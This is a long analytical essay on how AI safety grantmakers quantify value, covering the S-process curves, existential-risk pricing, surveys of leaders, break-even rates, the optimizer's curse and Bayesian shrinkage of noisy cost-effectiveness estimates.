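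The total value of a grant is the area under its curve. With $400,000, the split in the table scores 26, while giving everything to A and splitting the money equally each score 24.

The tradeoff rate in these curves changes with the size of the grants. At the start, a dollar to A is worth as much as $1.67 to B. Once A has received $200,000, a dollar to either is worth the same. A funder who relied on a survey with only the question "How many times as valuable is A as B?" would miss this change and might give B nothing.

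An anchor that raises all of a recommender's values by the same factor doesn't change the grants, but an error in only one applicant's curve does.

Taking turns favours applicants whom at least one recommender rates very highly. Suppose one recommender values the first dollar to A, B and C at 10, 0 and 7, and another values it at 0, 10 and 7. Each starts with their favourite, so if the budget is small, C gets nothing, even though it has the highest average value (7, compared with 5 for A and B). In 2025, the fund therefore added a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of all the real ones, weighted to give each recommender equal influence.

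### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in three groups, called tracks. The Main Track had no special theme, while the other two focused on fairness and freedom. Recommenders often supported applications from outside their own track.

| Track | Recommenders | Estimate before the round | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6 million to $12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2 million to $4 million | $13.99 million |
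| Fairness | 3 | $2 million to $4 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average | none | none | $3.58 million |

The fund's final recommendations totaled $34.33 million, but it expected to distribute $34.92 million because some applicants had already received emergency advances larger than their final recommendations. About $9.7 million of the recommended total was pledged as matching funds, which applicants will receive only if other donors give. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million went to work on AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity.

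The Freedom recommenders directed nearly eight times as much money as the same number of Fairness recommenders. The amount a recommender can direct depends on Tallinn's curves, so his judgments about the recommenders probably affected the totals as much as their judgments about projects did.

The simulated average also supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation, and $431,000 of the $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. It supplied none of the $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track. The other recommenders may still have valued the institute. Once some recommenders have given an applicant $1.5 million, the others may reasonably think that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

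In this case, the stated values clearly affected how much money was granted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund writes that the final amounts resulted from numbers that Tallinn and the recommenders entered as estimates of marginal utility. It is harder to tell whether the curves led to different grants than a simpler method would have. The fund could ask the same recommenders to propose a list of grants in the ordinary way before drawing any curves, then compare that list with the grants the curves produce.

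In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund reused the curves to simulate how the grants would change with another $5 million or $15 million.

| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Extra with $5 million more | Extra with $15 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR, which tests AI models | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
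| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |

METR would get 4.4% of the first $5 million but 9.9% of the next $10 million, while FAR AI's share would fall from 5% to 3.6%. A donor with a small sum and a donor with a large one could therefore draw different conclusions from the same curves. But part of the change occurs because Tallinn's curves for the recommenders did not extend beyond the first $5 million, so the fund divided the next $10 million between them in proportion to his earlier choices.

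The values may also influence how much Tallinn gives in total. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the fund distributed more than it had estimated in most rounds. In the first half of 2023, for example, it distributed $21 million after estimating $10 million. Tallinn may have given more after seeing how highly the recommenders valued the best remaining applications, but the fund may also just make cautious estimates. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that recommendations would come out between September and November.

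### Several funders with different curves

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, offers a version of this process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and $10 million from Tallinn if other funders matched it. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided.

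Funders and evaluators each state the order in which they would spend their money. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one is giving $1 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, and another is giving $3 million and would fund it up to $150,000. The first pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second then pays the last $50,000, which brings its total to $125,000.

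This rule gives funders a reason to understate how much they value a project. If the second funder would pay for the first $100,000 anyway, the first could pretend to have no interest and save $25,000 for something else. Lightcone Commons acknowledges that donors to nonprofits want to go last so they can keep their money for causes that only they care about. A funder may therefore enter a value that is too low, even if they know exactly what the project is worth to them.

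Evaluators might have the opposite incentive. They receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, or $20,000 for every $1 million. This rewards careful work if funders can recognise it, but it also rewards evaluators who are merely persuasive.

Most funders will probably rely on evaluators they trust. Habryka suggests that these funders spend about 10 hours getting to know the evaluators' work, and that funders who want to choose projects directly spend about 50 hours. A funder who relies on evaluators doesn't have to compare a researcher with a journalist, but does have to judge when one evaluator's next recommendation becomes less valuable than another's first.

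### Prices for reducing risk

A funder can use the fund's curves to rank applicants, but not to judge whether the best applicant is worth the cost. Some grantmakers have tried to make that judgment by pricing AI safety work in terms of existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future.

In November 2021, Linch Zhang, who has worked as a grantmaker, wrote that he would feel comfortable funding projects that reduced existential risk by about 0.01 percentage points for about $100 million. For urgent opportunities, he leaned towards paying about $300 million for the same reduction. Zhang called these thoughts "very fragile". He also wanted the estimates of risk reduction to be resilient, meaning that further research would be unlikely to change them much.

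A bar like this shows how much a researcher must reduce the risk to justify a given price. At $100 million per 0.01 percentage points, spending $1 million must reduce the risk by one in a million. The median of $2.5 million that leaders gave for a technical safety researcher in 2018 is justified if the researcher reduces the risk by one in 400,000. The $125,000 from Scott Alexander's informal survey requires a reduction of one in 8 million. MATS adds a person to the field for about $51,000, so it meets the bar if each person reduces the risk by about one in 20 million.

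Nobody can observe effects this small, so grantmakers have to estimate them. They usually start with the effect of a whole field or campaign and work out how much one more person or dollar would add.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, tried something similar around 2020, when it estimated the value of its last dollar. Its weak lower bound for large-scale grantmaking against existential risk was one world saved from a biological catastrophe for every $200 trillion. Scaled linearly from 0.01 to 100 percentage points, Zhang's bar is $1 trillion, which is 200 times as demanding. But Open Philanthropy wanted a level that its spending would almost certainly beat, while Zhang described grants he would be happy to make.

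In March 2026, an adviser to AI safety donors proposed a unit that also covers projects whose benefits don't come from preventing a catastrophe. On the adviser's scale, the expected value of the future is 100, and its value if the Sun exploded now would be 0. A project that raises the value from 100 to 101 for $5 billion has a cost-effectiveness of 1x, and one that does so for $250 million has a cost-effectiveness of 20x.

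To convert a reduction in risk into this unit, one needs to know how likely a good future already is. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI systems take over, and that such a future has no value. Reducing that chance by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 60% to 61%, which increases the expected value of the future by 1.67%. If the chance of a takeover were 80%, the same reduction would increase the expected value by 5%, because the chance of avoiding a takeover would rise from 20% to 21%.

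At an existential risk of 45%, Zhang's $100 million bar is 0.9x and the $300 million version is 0.3x. The adviser suggests that a dollar donated in 2021 might have been worth four times as much as one donated in early 2026. If so, the bars fall to 0.2x and 0.07x in 2026 dollars. Open Philanthropy's lower bound is 0.0025x before any such adjustment.

### How much is another dollar to AI safety nonprofits worth?

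The adviser used the unit to estimate the value of a donation to AI safety nonprofits in general. Some of the inputs in the adviser's examples are real beliefs and others are placeholders, so the result is best read as a demonstration. The steps are:

1. In one year, the nonprofits together reduce the chance of an AI takeover by 0.8 percentage points. At 1.67% per point, this improves the future by 1.33%.
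2. They also improve futures without a takeover by 0.6%, for a total of 1.93%, which the adviser rounds to 2%.
3. The nonprofits spend $1 billion a year, so an extra 1% of funding is $10 million.
4. That extra 1% increases the value of their work by only 0.1%, because the best people and projects already have money. It therefore improves the future by 0.1% of 2%, or 0.002%.
5. At 1x, $10 million also buys an improvement of 0.002%, so another dollar to the nonprofits scores 1x.

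The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Input | Adviser's figure | Lower figure and result | Higher figure and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI takeover | 40% | 20%: 0.8x | 60%: 1.3x |
| Reduction in that chance | 0.8 points | 0.4 points: 0.6x | 1.6 points: 1.6x |
| Improvement to other futures | 0.6% | 0.3%: 0.8x | 1.2%: 1.3x |
| Yearly spending | $1 billion | $500 million: 1.9x | $2 billion: 0.5x |
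| Extra value from 1% more funding | 0.1% | 0.02%: 0.2x | 0.67%: 6.4x |

The last input has the largest effect because its range is the widest. The adviser writes that the average dollar is generally 1.5 to 50 times as good as the next one, and these limits correspond to the figures of 0.67% and 0.02%. For the nonprofits, the average dollar is about 10 times as good as the next one, so a funder who confused average with marginal value would overestimate the benefit of a donation tenfold.

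The nonprofits' effect on the chance of a takeover could be just as important. The table only shows the results of halving and doubling it, but nobody has measured it, and someone who thought the nonprofits achieved a tenth as much in total would get a score of 0.1x. The yearly spending is the easiest input to check because organisations publish their budgets, but checking it would remove little of the uncertainty.

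The adviser's other examples are political. If electing a particular supporter of AI safety to the US House of Representatives would improve the future by 0.25%, and $1 million would raise the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, the donation scores 75x. A new $50 million political fund for AI safety scores 5x on average. If these scores are taken literally, a dollar to the candidate does 75 times as much good as a dollar to the nonprofits. The adviser warns against comparing all dollars directly, because money that large donors can give to nonprofits is much easier to find than small political donations, so each kind of money needs its own minimum score.

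### For and against putting numbers on grants

The adviser says that such numbers strongly influence their team's decisions. But the team keeps its real values for important goals private, so outsiders can't tell from the published examples whether the numbers changed any decision. A score of 75x might have contributed to a donation, or the adviser might have already decided to support the candidate.

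The adviser argues for using numbers mainly because they allow comparisons between different kinds of work. A specialist in technical research may spend months choosing the best research proposal without asking whether the money would do more good in politics. If typical projects in one area are more than ten times as good as those in another, choosing the right area matters more than choosing the best project within it. Intuition is little help in comparing areas because their projects have so little in common. Writing down an estimate also shows which step two people disagree on, such as the effect of another $1 million on an election.

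Numbers can also encourage a grantmaker to look for better opportunities. Moving $1 million from a project at 1x to one at 10x creates as much extra value as giving another $9 million to projects at 1x. Moving it to a project at 1.5x adds only as much as another $500,000 at 1x.

But the adviser thinks that most people, including many who are comfortable with mathematics, choose the numbers badly. Their conclusions then depend more on their errors than on real differences between projects, and they would do better to rely on intuition. The adviser says that good estimates require knowledge of the subject, a feel for numbers and perhaps experience of forecasting or trading. People also need to spend some time putting numbers on many things, arguing about them with others and resolving the largest inconsistencies in their views. The adviser claims to estimate well in many cases but doesn't try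 to prove it.

A reader objected that the method is least convincing for the comparisons where it is supposed to help most. If two research programmes both work by training more researchers, the value of a researcher cancels out when a grantmaker compares them. When the grantmaker compares a research programme with an election campaign, nothing cancels, and each conversion adds error. The adviser agrees that people should make the narrower comparison whenever they can, but thinks funders still need the broader one.

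The reader pointed to the climate team at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. The team compares projects numerically using the uncertainties the projects share, without converting everything into a single unit. The reader also wanted people to publish and compare their conversion rates more often because of the inconsistencies and disagreements in Nuño Sempere's document experiment.

As far as the adviser knows, no other team of AI safety grantmakers relies so heavily on numbers. A common alternative is to keep a list of projects that seem about equally good, note how they compare with the funding bar, and ask whether a new proposal is better or worse. This method uses a tradeoff rate without stating it, since a grantmaker who funds a $200,000 research project and rejects a $200,000 policy project has judged the research project to be worth more.

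### Research years and viewer minutes

A funder can avoid putting a value on existential risk by comparing projects on an intermediate result they share. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, did this in 2023 with a model called *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The model estimates the benefit of student programmes in quality-adjusted research years and uses the same unit for professional researchers' events.

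One such year is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to mislead them). The model adjusts the value of a year for people or topics that differ from this standard, discounts later work, and allows for people leaving the profession.

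Suppose a programme costs $400,000 and takes 100 students, five of whom become safety researchers, compared with two without the programme. If each of the three additional researchers contributes the equivalent of eight years at peak productivity after discounting, the programme adds 24 research years. If they work on a topic half as relevant as adversarial robustness, the total falls to 12 quality-adjusted years, or 30 per $1 million. If the topic is twice as relevant as adversarial robustness, the programme adds 120 per $1 million.

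The cost and the number of students are facts. The organisers can track how many students became researchers, and could estimate how many would have done so anyway by comparing them with rejected applicants of similar ability. The relevance of a topic is a judgment, and so is the number of doctoral students whose work equals that of one research scientist. In this made-up example, changing the relevance weight alone quadruples the result. If all the programmes lead to the same topic, the weight cancels out and the ranking is more reliable. But if one trains people in robustness and another in a much more speculative field, the relevance weight could determine which ranks first.

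Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen took a similar approach to AI safety YouTube channels in 2025. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching by weights for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the videos conveyed their message, and how well that message matched what the two researchers considered important. They then divided by the cost to get quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar.

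Watching time and spending can be measured, though a channel whose creator works unpaid will look cheaper than it is. The weights are judgments, and they are multiplied together. If one person sets each of the three weights three times as high as another person does, their final scores differ by a factor of 27. A channel for policymakers could therefore score well above or far below one with many times its audience, depending on who sets the weights, even if everyone agrees on the viewing figures.

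The unit also adds minutes across viewers, so ten minutes watched by each of six people count as much as an hour watched by one person if the weights are the same. The six shorter views may matter more when a video introduces a new idea, while the single hour may matter more when it persuades someone to change careers. A funder comparing a channel with a training programme also has to decide how many minutes are worth as much as one researcher.

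A published ranking is not evidence that a funder followed it. To show that either model changed a grant, a funder would have to say what it had planned to give before seeing the model's results.

### Budgets inferred from a survey

Rethink Priorities suggested a budget of $2 million a year for recruiting one junior person, based on the average value of $2,037,500 that leaders gave in 2024. It added that even a 10% chance of such a recruit might justify $200,000. The same calculation gives about $730,000 for a 10% chance of recruiting someone with the potential of a typical senior hire. In each case, the recruit must be someone who would not otherwise have joined.

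These budgets are also ceilings, because a project that spends $2 million on one recruit only breaks even. A funder can do much better if another project finds similar people for less. MATS adds a person to AI safety for about $51,000, one-fortieth of the $2,037,500. The two projects' recruits are not equivalent, but the gap is large enough that a funder should look for cheaper ways of recruiting before paying close to the ceiling.

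Another answer in the same survey provides a rough check on the $2 million value of a typical junior recruit. Leaders considered one highly engaged member of the community about as valuable as 10,000 people who encountered effective altruism in a form such as a long article, not counting any who later became highly engaged. If a highly engaged member were worth as much as a typical junior recruit, each reader would be worth about $204, and it would be justifiable to spend $2 million on an article that reached 10,000 people and recruited nobody. A funder who finds this absurd should doubt the recruit's value, the 10,000 figure or the assumption that the two kinds of member are equally valuable.

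Before the survey began, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which recommended a grant for the project, warned that readers might defer to the results without considering whether they applied to their own situation. Rethink Priorities repeated the warning and didn't report that any funder had set a budget by deferring to the results.

The survey also asked leaders how the community should divide its resources, which gives a budget without needing a dollar value for each recruit. On average, leaders would give 26.8% to work on AI, though individual answers ranged from about 5% to 45%. These shares are easier to apply than a value of $2 million per recruit, but a funder can't tell from them what to do if AI projects become twice as expensive or the total budget doubles.

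### Asking for "more" or "less"

In a February 2026 survey, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders who work on existential risk, said whether the community should direct more or less towards various risks "on the current margin". They answered on a five-point scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2), without giving figures for spending. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers.

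Respondents most strongly supported work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted to give it more or much more. Work on improving the future beyond avoiding catastrophe averaged +0.51. Work on misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected highly capable AI by 2032 leaned towards giving this work more resources, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

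Respondents could also name up to three fields that should get significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US were chosen most often. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options.

Critics questioned whom the answers represented. One thought the organisers had selected people partly because they shared the outlook of a group that the critic guessed accounted for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed several groups whose leading figures they thought should have been there, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. This critic also worried that a large gathering includes many people who aren't leaders, so the average answer is a poor guide to what the leaders think. One attendee considered about half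 of the groups on the list decently represented.

The organisers had also asked attendees to read memos before the meeting, and some prominent memos argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The critic thought the process was circular, because organisers invite people with similar views, give them memos by leading members of the same group and then report the results as the opinion of leaders in the field. A defender of the survey replied that the organisers had soon begun ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. The defender agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested. Comparing answers given before and after the memos appeared would give a rough idea of its size, although early respondents may differ from late ones in other ways.

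The word "margin" was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have thought they were being asked which areas deserved additional money, so they could answer "more" for all of them. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that their answers mainly showed which were most neglected.

Even with a clear definition, a funder could not work out from the scores how much money to move. Suppose the community spends $300 million a year on misaligned AI and $10 million on AI-enabled human takeover. Someone who wanted to move $10 million from the first to the second would answer "less" for misaligned AI and "much more" for human takeover, yet would still spend nearly 15 times as much on misaligned AI. The score of −0.14 is therefore compatible with thinking that misaligned AI is by far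 the larger problem, especially since a respondent who assumed a fixed budget had to cut one area to increase another.

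## How wrong can a rate be before it sends money to the wrong place?

An error of a tenth can lead a funder to the wrong grant if the rate is close to the point where the decision changes, but a rate far from that point can be wrong by a factor of ten and still lead to the right grant.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on a programme that would add four researchers to the field, or give the money to a general fund. The break-even rate is the value of a researcher at which the two options are equally good:

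break-even rate = cost / extra researchers = $1,000,000 / 4 = $250,000

The programme is the better use of money only if a researcher is worth more than $250,000 in donations to the fund. A funder who used the $125,000 rate from Scott Alexander's 2024 survey would reject it, and one who used the leaders' 2018 median of $2.5 million would accept it. But MATS adds a person to the field for $51,000, which is below both rates, so a funder choosing between MATS and the fund would choose MATS at either rate, even though the rates differ twentyfold.

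An error that stays on one side of the line costs nothing. An error that crosses the line costs the difference in value between the two options:

| True value of a researcher | Rate the funder uses | Decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | Fund | None |
| $240,000 | $260,000 | Fund | $40,000 |
| $125,000 | $2.5 million | Fund | $500,000 |
| $2.5 million | $125,000 | Reject | $9 million |

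The last two rates are both wrong by a factor of 20, but wrongly rejecting the programme costs 18 times as much as wrongly funding it. This is because wrongly funding a harmless programme can lose at most the $1 million spent, while the loss from wrongly rejecting a programme has no such limit.

Pannell's (2021) blog post on benefit-cost analysis, *357. BCA criticisms 2*, calls break-even analysis a very simple, "arguably even simplistic" way to test how much an input matters. The analysis varies one input and holds the rest fixed, but the number of extra researchers is also uncertain. If two of the four would have entered the field anyway, the break-even rate doubles to $500,000.

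### The chance of choosing correctly

A funder can use the break-even rate to find how large an error must be to matter, but not how likely such an error is. The adviser who scores donations by how much they improve the future also explains how to estimate that likelihood. The method assumes log-normal errors (the logarithms of the estimates have normally distributed errors), so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

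Suppose two projects' estimates each have a 50% interval of a factor of 1.7 either way. In other words, there is an even chance that the true value lies within a factor of 1.7 of the estimate. The adviser gets this figure for an estimate that multiplies four independent inputs, each with an interval of a factor of 1.3. One project looks 2.1 times as good as the other. The chance that it really is better follows in four steps:

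1. The natural logarithm of 1.7 is 0.53.
2. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre, so the standard deviation of each error is 0.53 / 0.674, or 0.79.
3. If the two errors are independent, the error in the ratio has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.79, or 1.11.
4. The logarithm of 2.1 is 0.74, which is 0.67 of those standard deviations. About 75% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the chance is 75%.

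For an apparent advantage of R and an interval of a factor of q, the formula is

chance of a correct choice = Φ(0.674 × ln R / (√2 × ln q))

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

| 50% interval of each estimate | Looks 2.1 times as good | Looks 10 times as good | Looks 100 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.7 | 75% | 98% | over 99% |
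| Factor of 3 | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| Factor of 10 | 56% | 68% | 83% |

Besides independent errors, these figures assume that the funder had no idea beforehand how much such projects differ.

When a funder compares a rate with a known break-even rate, only one of the two numbers has an error, so the √2 factor does not apply. Suppose an adviser values a researcher at $125,000 and is typically off by a factor of 4.7, as leaders may have been in 2018. Rejecting the four-researcher programme would be right 67% of the time. If the adviser had said $2.5 million, funding it would be right 93% of the time.

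A choice that is probably right can still do less good on average than the alternative. With that much uncertainty around $125,000, a researcher might be worth several million dollars, which raises the average of the plausible values to about $415,000. Four researchers would be worth $1.66 million on average, so a funder who wanted to do the most good on average would pay the $1 million despite a 67% chance of regretting it. However, this conclusion depends on very high values that may only be errors in the adviser's estimate.

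### The optimizer's curse

High estimates deserve particular suspicion when a funder has picked them from a larger set. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect its actual value to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

Suppose several grants are equally good, so their estimates differ only because of errors, and the funder picks the grant with the highest estimate. According to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, and by about two with 30. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the chosen grant typically looks about seven times as good as it is with three options, and about a hundred times with 30.

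Bidders at auctions have a similar problem, because the bidder who overestimates the prize most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on bias and noise in decisions, cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. The correction to that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The table gives the spacing and the overestimates in standard deviations of the error.

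| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the overestimate for a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.

An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in an estimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option, which it calls regret. Suppose grant A is worth 10 and grant B is worth 8, but the funder estimates them at 9 and 12 and picks B. The estimate of B is too high by 4, but the regret is only 2, the difference between what A and B are worth. In the paper's simulations of experiments that compare treatments, picking the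 treatment with the highest uncorrected estimate kept regret lowest.

A funder who has to give the whole budget to one of several equally uncertain projects can pick the one with the highest estimate, even though that estimate is probably too high. The overestimate does more harm when the funder compares that project with a fixed bar, such as a break-even rate, since the project may pass only because of the error.

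Choosing the option with the highest estimate also does harm when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charitable interventions whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" interventions and 200 lives for 15 "speculative" ones. The speculative interventions were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. A funder who chose the grounded intervention with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the speculative intervention with the highest estimate.

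Most AI safety grants are speculative in this sense. An estimate for an untested advocacy campaign probably contains more error than one for a training programme that has tracked its graduates for years. If a funder compares the two and the campaign ranks higher, that larger error may be the reason.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected of such a project before evaluating it, which statisticians call the prior mean. This pulls extreme estimates back towards the ordinary, and the noisier the estimate, the stronger the pull:

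corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / true spread)²)

Both spreads are standard deviations, and the true spread measures how much projects actually differ. Suppose the true spread is 0.5 and the spread of errors is 1 on a base-ten logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of projects are within a factor of 3.2 of the typical one, and about two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of 10 of the truth. The errors are twice as spread out as the true values, so α = 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2.

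A project that looks 100 times as good as a typical one scores 2 on this scale. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.4, and 10^0.4 is about 2.5, so the apparent 100-fold advantage shrinks to about 2.5-fold. The same shrinkage applies when one project looks 100 times as good as another with the same prior mean and the same uncertainty. The chance that the better-looking project really is better is then 74%, compared with the 92% one would calculate by ignoring the true spread.

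Shrinking estimates can change their order if they differ in uncertainty, but not if they all shrink by the same proportion. Suppose a well-studied programme looks five times as good as a typical project, with a spread of errors of 0.3. Its α is 0.74, so its advantage shrinks only to 3.3-fold. It now ranks above the speculative project that had looked 100 times as good as a typical one. In titotal's simulation, a funder using uncorrected estimates usually picked the wrong one of the two leading candidates, while a funder using corrected estimates picked the right one 75% of the time.

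Shrinkage also changes which projects pass a bar. If a funder supports anything that looks at least ten times as good as a typical project, about 19% of the speculative projects in this example will pass, although only 2% are really that good. After shrinkage, a speculative project would have to look 100,000 times as good to pass, so the funder would reject nearly all of them, including the 2%. *Decision System Engineering* also finds that a fixed bar lets in too many members of the noisier group when applied to raw scores, and too few when applied to shrunken ones.

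The formula requires the true spread, which nobody can observe directly, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a spread of errors of 1, an apparent 100-fold advantage shrinks as follows:

| True spread on the log scale | α | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 0.8 | 40-fold |

Nuño Sempere's experiment on documents showed that people disagree widely about this spread. If a few AI safety grants produce most of the value, as many funders expect, a normal distribution also understates how often a project really is exceptional. The formula would then discount the grants that a funder most wants to find. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports a similar failure in experiments, where a prior centred on small effects shrinks the estimates too much when the true effects are large.

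GiveWell, which faces the same problem with better data, has decided against a formal correction. Noah Haber, a winner of its contest for criticism, had recommended ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of plausible values. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), GiveWell replies that this would correct twice for the same problem, because its staff already reduce doubtful inputs. For example, they multiply the estimated effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 0.13, since it comes from a single trial and seems implausibly large. GiveWell finds it easier to apply common sense to one input than to a final figure, but admits it doesn't know whether these adjustments make its estimates more accurate.

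Better evidence helps more than any correction. With 30 interventions and titotal's figures, the one that looks best actually saves about 90 lives per $1 million on average when the errors have a standard deviation of 200, and about 180 when the standard deviation is 50. A funder with $100 million could therefore spend up to half of it on reducing the errors that much and save at least as many lives as it would have without doing so. Few real evaluations could reduce errors by this amount, especially in AI safety.

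### Which errors cancel

Some errors drop out of a comparison however large they are. Suppose one programme adds 30 researchers for $1 million and another adds 20 equally good ones for the same price. If v is the value of a researcher, the ratio between the programmes is

(30 × v) / (20 × v) = 1.5

The first programme is 1.5 times as good whether v is $50,000 or $5 million.

An analyst who gives each project a separate range can lose information about how the projects compare. *Relative value functions*, from QURI, the institute where Sempere worked on his experiments, gives an example using money. Someone might estimate that giving $1 to an average person is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, and giving $5 between 0.005 and 500. A reader who treated the two ranges as independent would calculate about a one-in-three chance that $1 is worth more than $5. QURI therefore proposes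 recording the ratio between each pair of items, which here is almost certainly close to five.

Estimates for two projects often share only part of their error. If the errors in the logarithms of two equally uncertain estimates have a correlation of ρ, the √2 in the formula for the probability of a correct choice becomes √(2(1 − ρ)). When each estimate has a 50% interval extending a factor of 3 in either direction, a project that looks 2.1 times as good is actually better 63% of the time if the errors are independent, and 85% of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

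Estimates for different kinds of work have much less in common. To compare a training programme with an election campaign, a funder might estimate how many trainees become researchers, how much useful research they do and how far that research reduces the risk from AI. For the campaign, they would estimate how many votes a donation wins, how those votes affect legislation and how far the legislation reduces the risk. If each of these six steps has an independent 50% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, one project has to look about 15 times as good as the other to have a 75% chance of being better. If the comparison is between two training programmes that share the last two steps, one only has to look 4.7 times as good.

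Even when an error cancels out between options that share it, it still affects how they compare with other options. For example, overvaluing researchers doesn't change the ranking of training programmes, but it makes all of them look too good compared with policy work.

### Acting on poor numbers

Even if a funder declines to state a rate because the errors are so large, its grants still imply one. Suppose a fund pays $1 million for a programme that adds four researchers and rejects another at the same price that would add two equally good ones. If the money would otherwise have gone to the same alternative in both cases, the fund has acted as if a researcher were worth between $250,000 and $500,000. If it also rejects a $1 million programme that would add ten, it has passed up ten researchers for the price it paid for four, and without a stated rate, nobody may notice that its decisions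 conflict.

Government agencies also make decisions that depend on values they haven't stated. US regulators have to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, but *Unquantified Benefits* (2016) observes that they often refuse to put a money value on the benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, wrote an eight-volume report on mercury emissions without putting a money value on the benefits. An agency that approves a rule anyway has judged that the benefits are worth at least what the rule costs.

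A reader of Pannell's blog argued that skipping a benefit-cost analysis might hide the uncertainty but wouldn't remove it. Ranking projects by gut feeling doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse either because, as titotal points out, gut feelings are also estimates that contain errors.

Implied rates are weaker evidence of what a funder believes than this argument suggests. The fund may have rejected the cheaper programme because it doubted the organisers or expected another donor to pay. A single decision also gives only an upper or lower limit on the rate, and a funder who roughly judges one grant hasn't committed to using the same rate for the next.

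Stating a rate may lead people to trust it more than they should, as many did with the 2017 figures for the value of a hire. It can also draw attention away from better evidence that nobody has put into numbers. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested this in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, participants chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. When the ratings were shown as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were shown as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars.

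The same shift appeared when people made real donations to charity, and it was stronger among those who felt comfortable with numbers, as many grantmakers presumably do. A grant committee that reads "$125,000 per researcher" next to a written account of weak mentors may therefore give the account too little weight, even if it is much more reliable than the figure.

But the committee will see a grant's cost as a number whether or not anyone states a rate. If it has only a written description of the benefits, the same bias should push it towards cheap projects. Chang and colleagues' results are an argument against putting numbers on only some of the considerations. A funder could avoid that by either adding numbers or removing them.

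GiveWell treats its best-guess estimates as most important, but also considers expert opinion and the track records of programmes and the organisations that run them. It hasn't settled how much weight these other factors should get. AI safety funders have fewer track records to consult, and their experts' opinions may contain the same errors as the rates.

A funder who doesn't trust the available rates can still publish the break-even rate. The US Office of Management and Budget has recommended that agencies do this when they can't put a price on a benefit. Advisers then only have to judge whether a researcher is worth more than $250,000, and they may agree about that even if their estimates differ tenfold.

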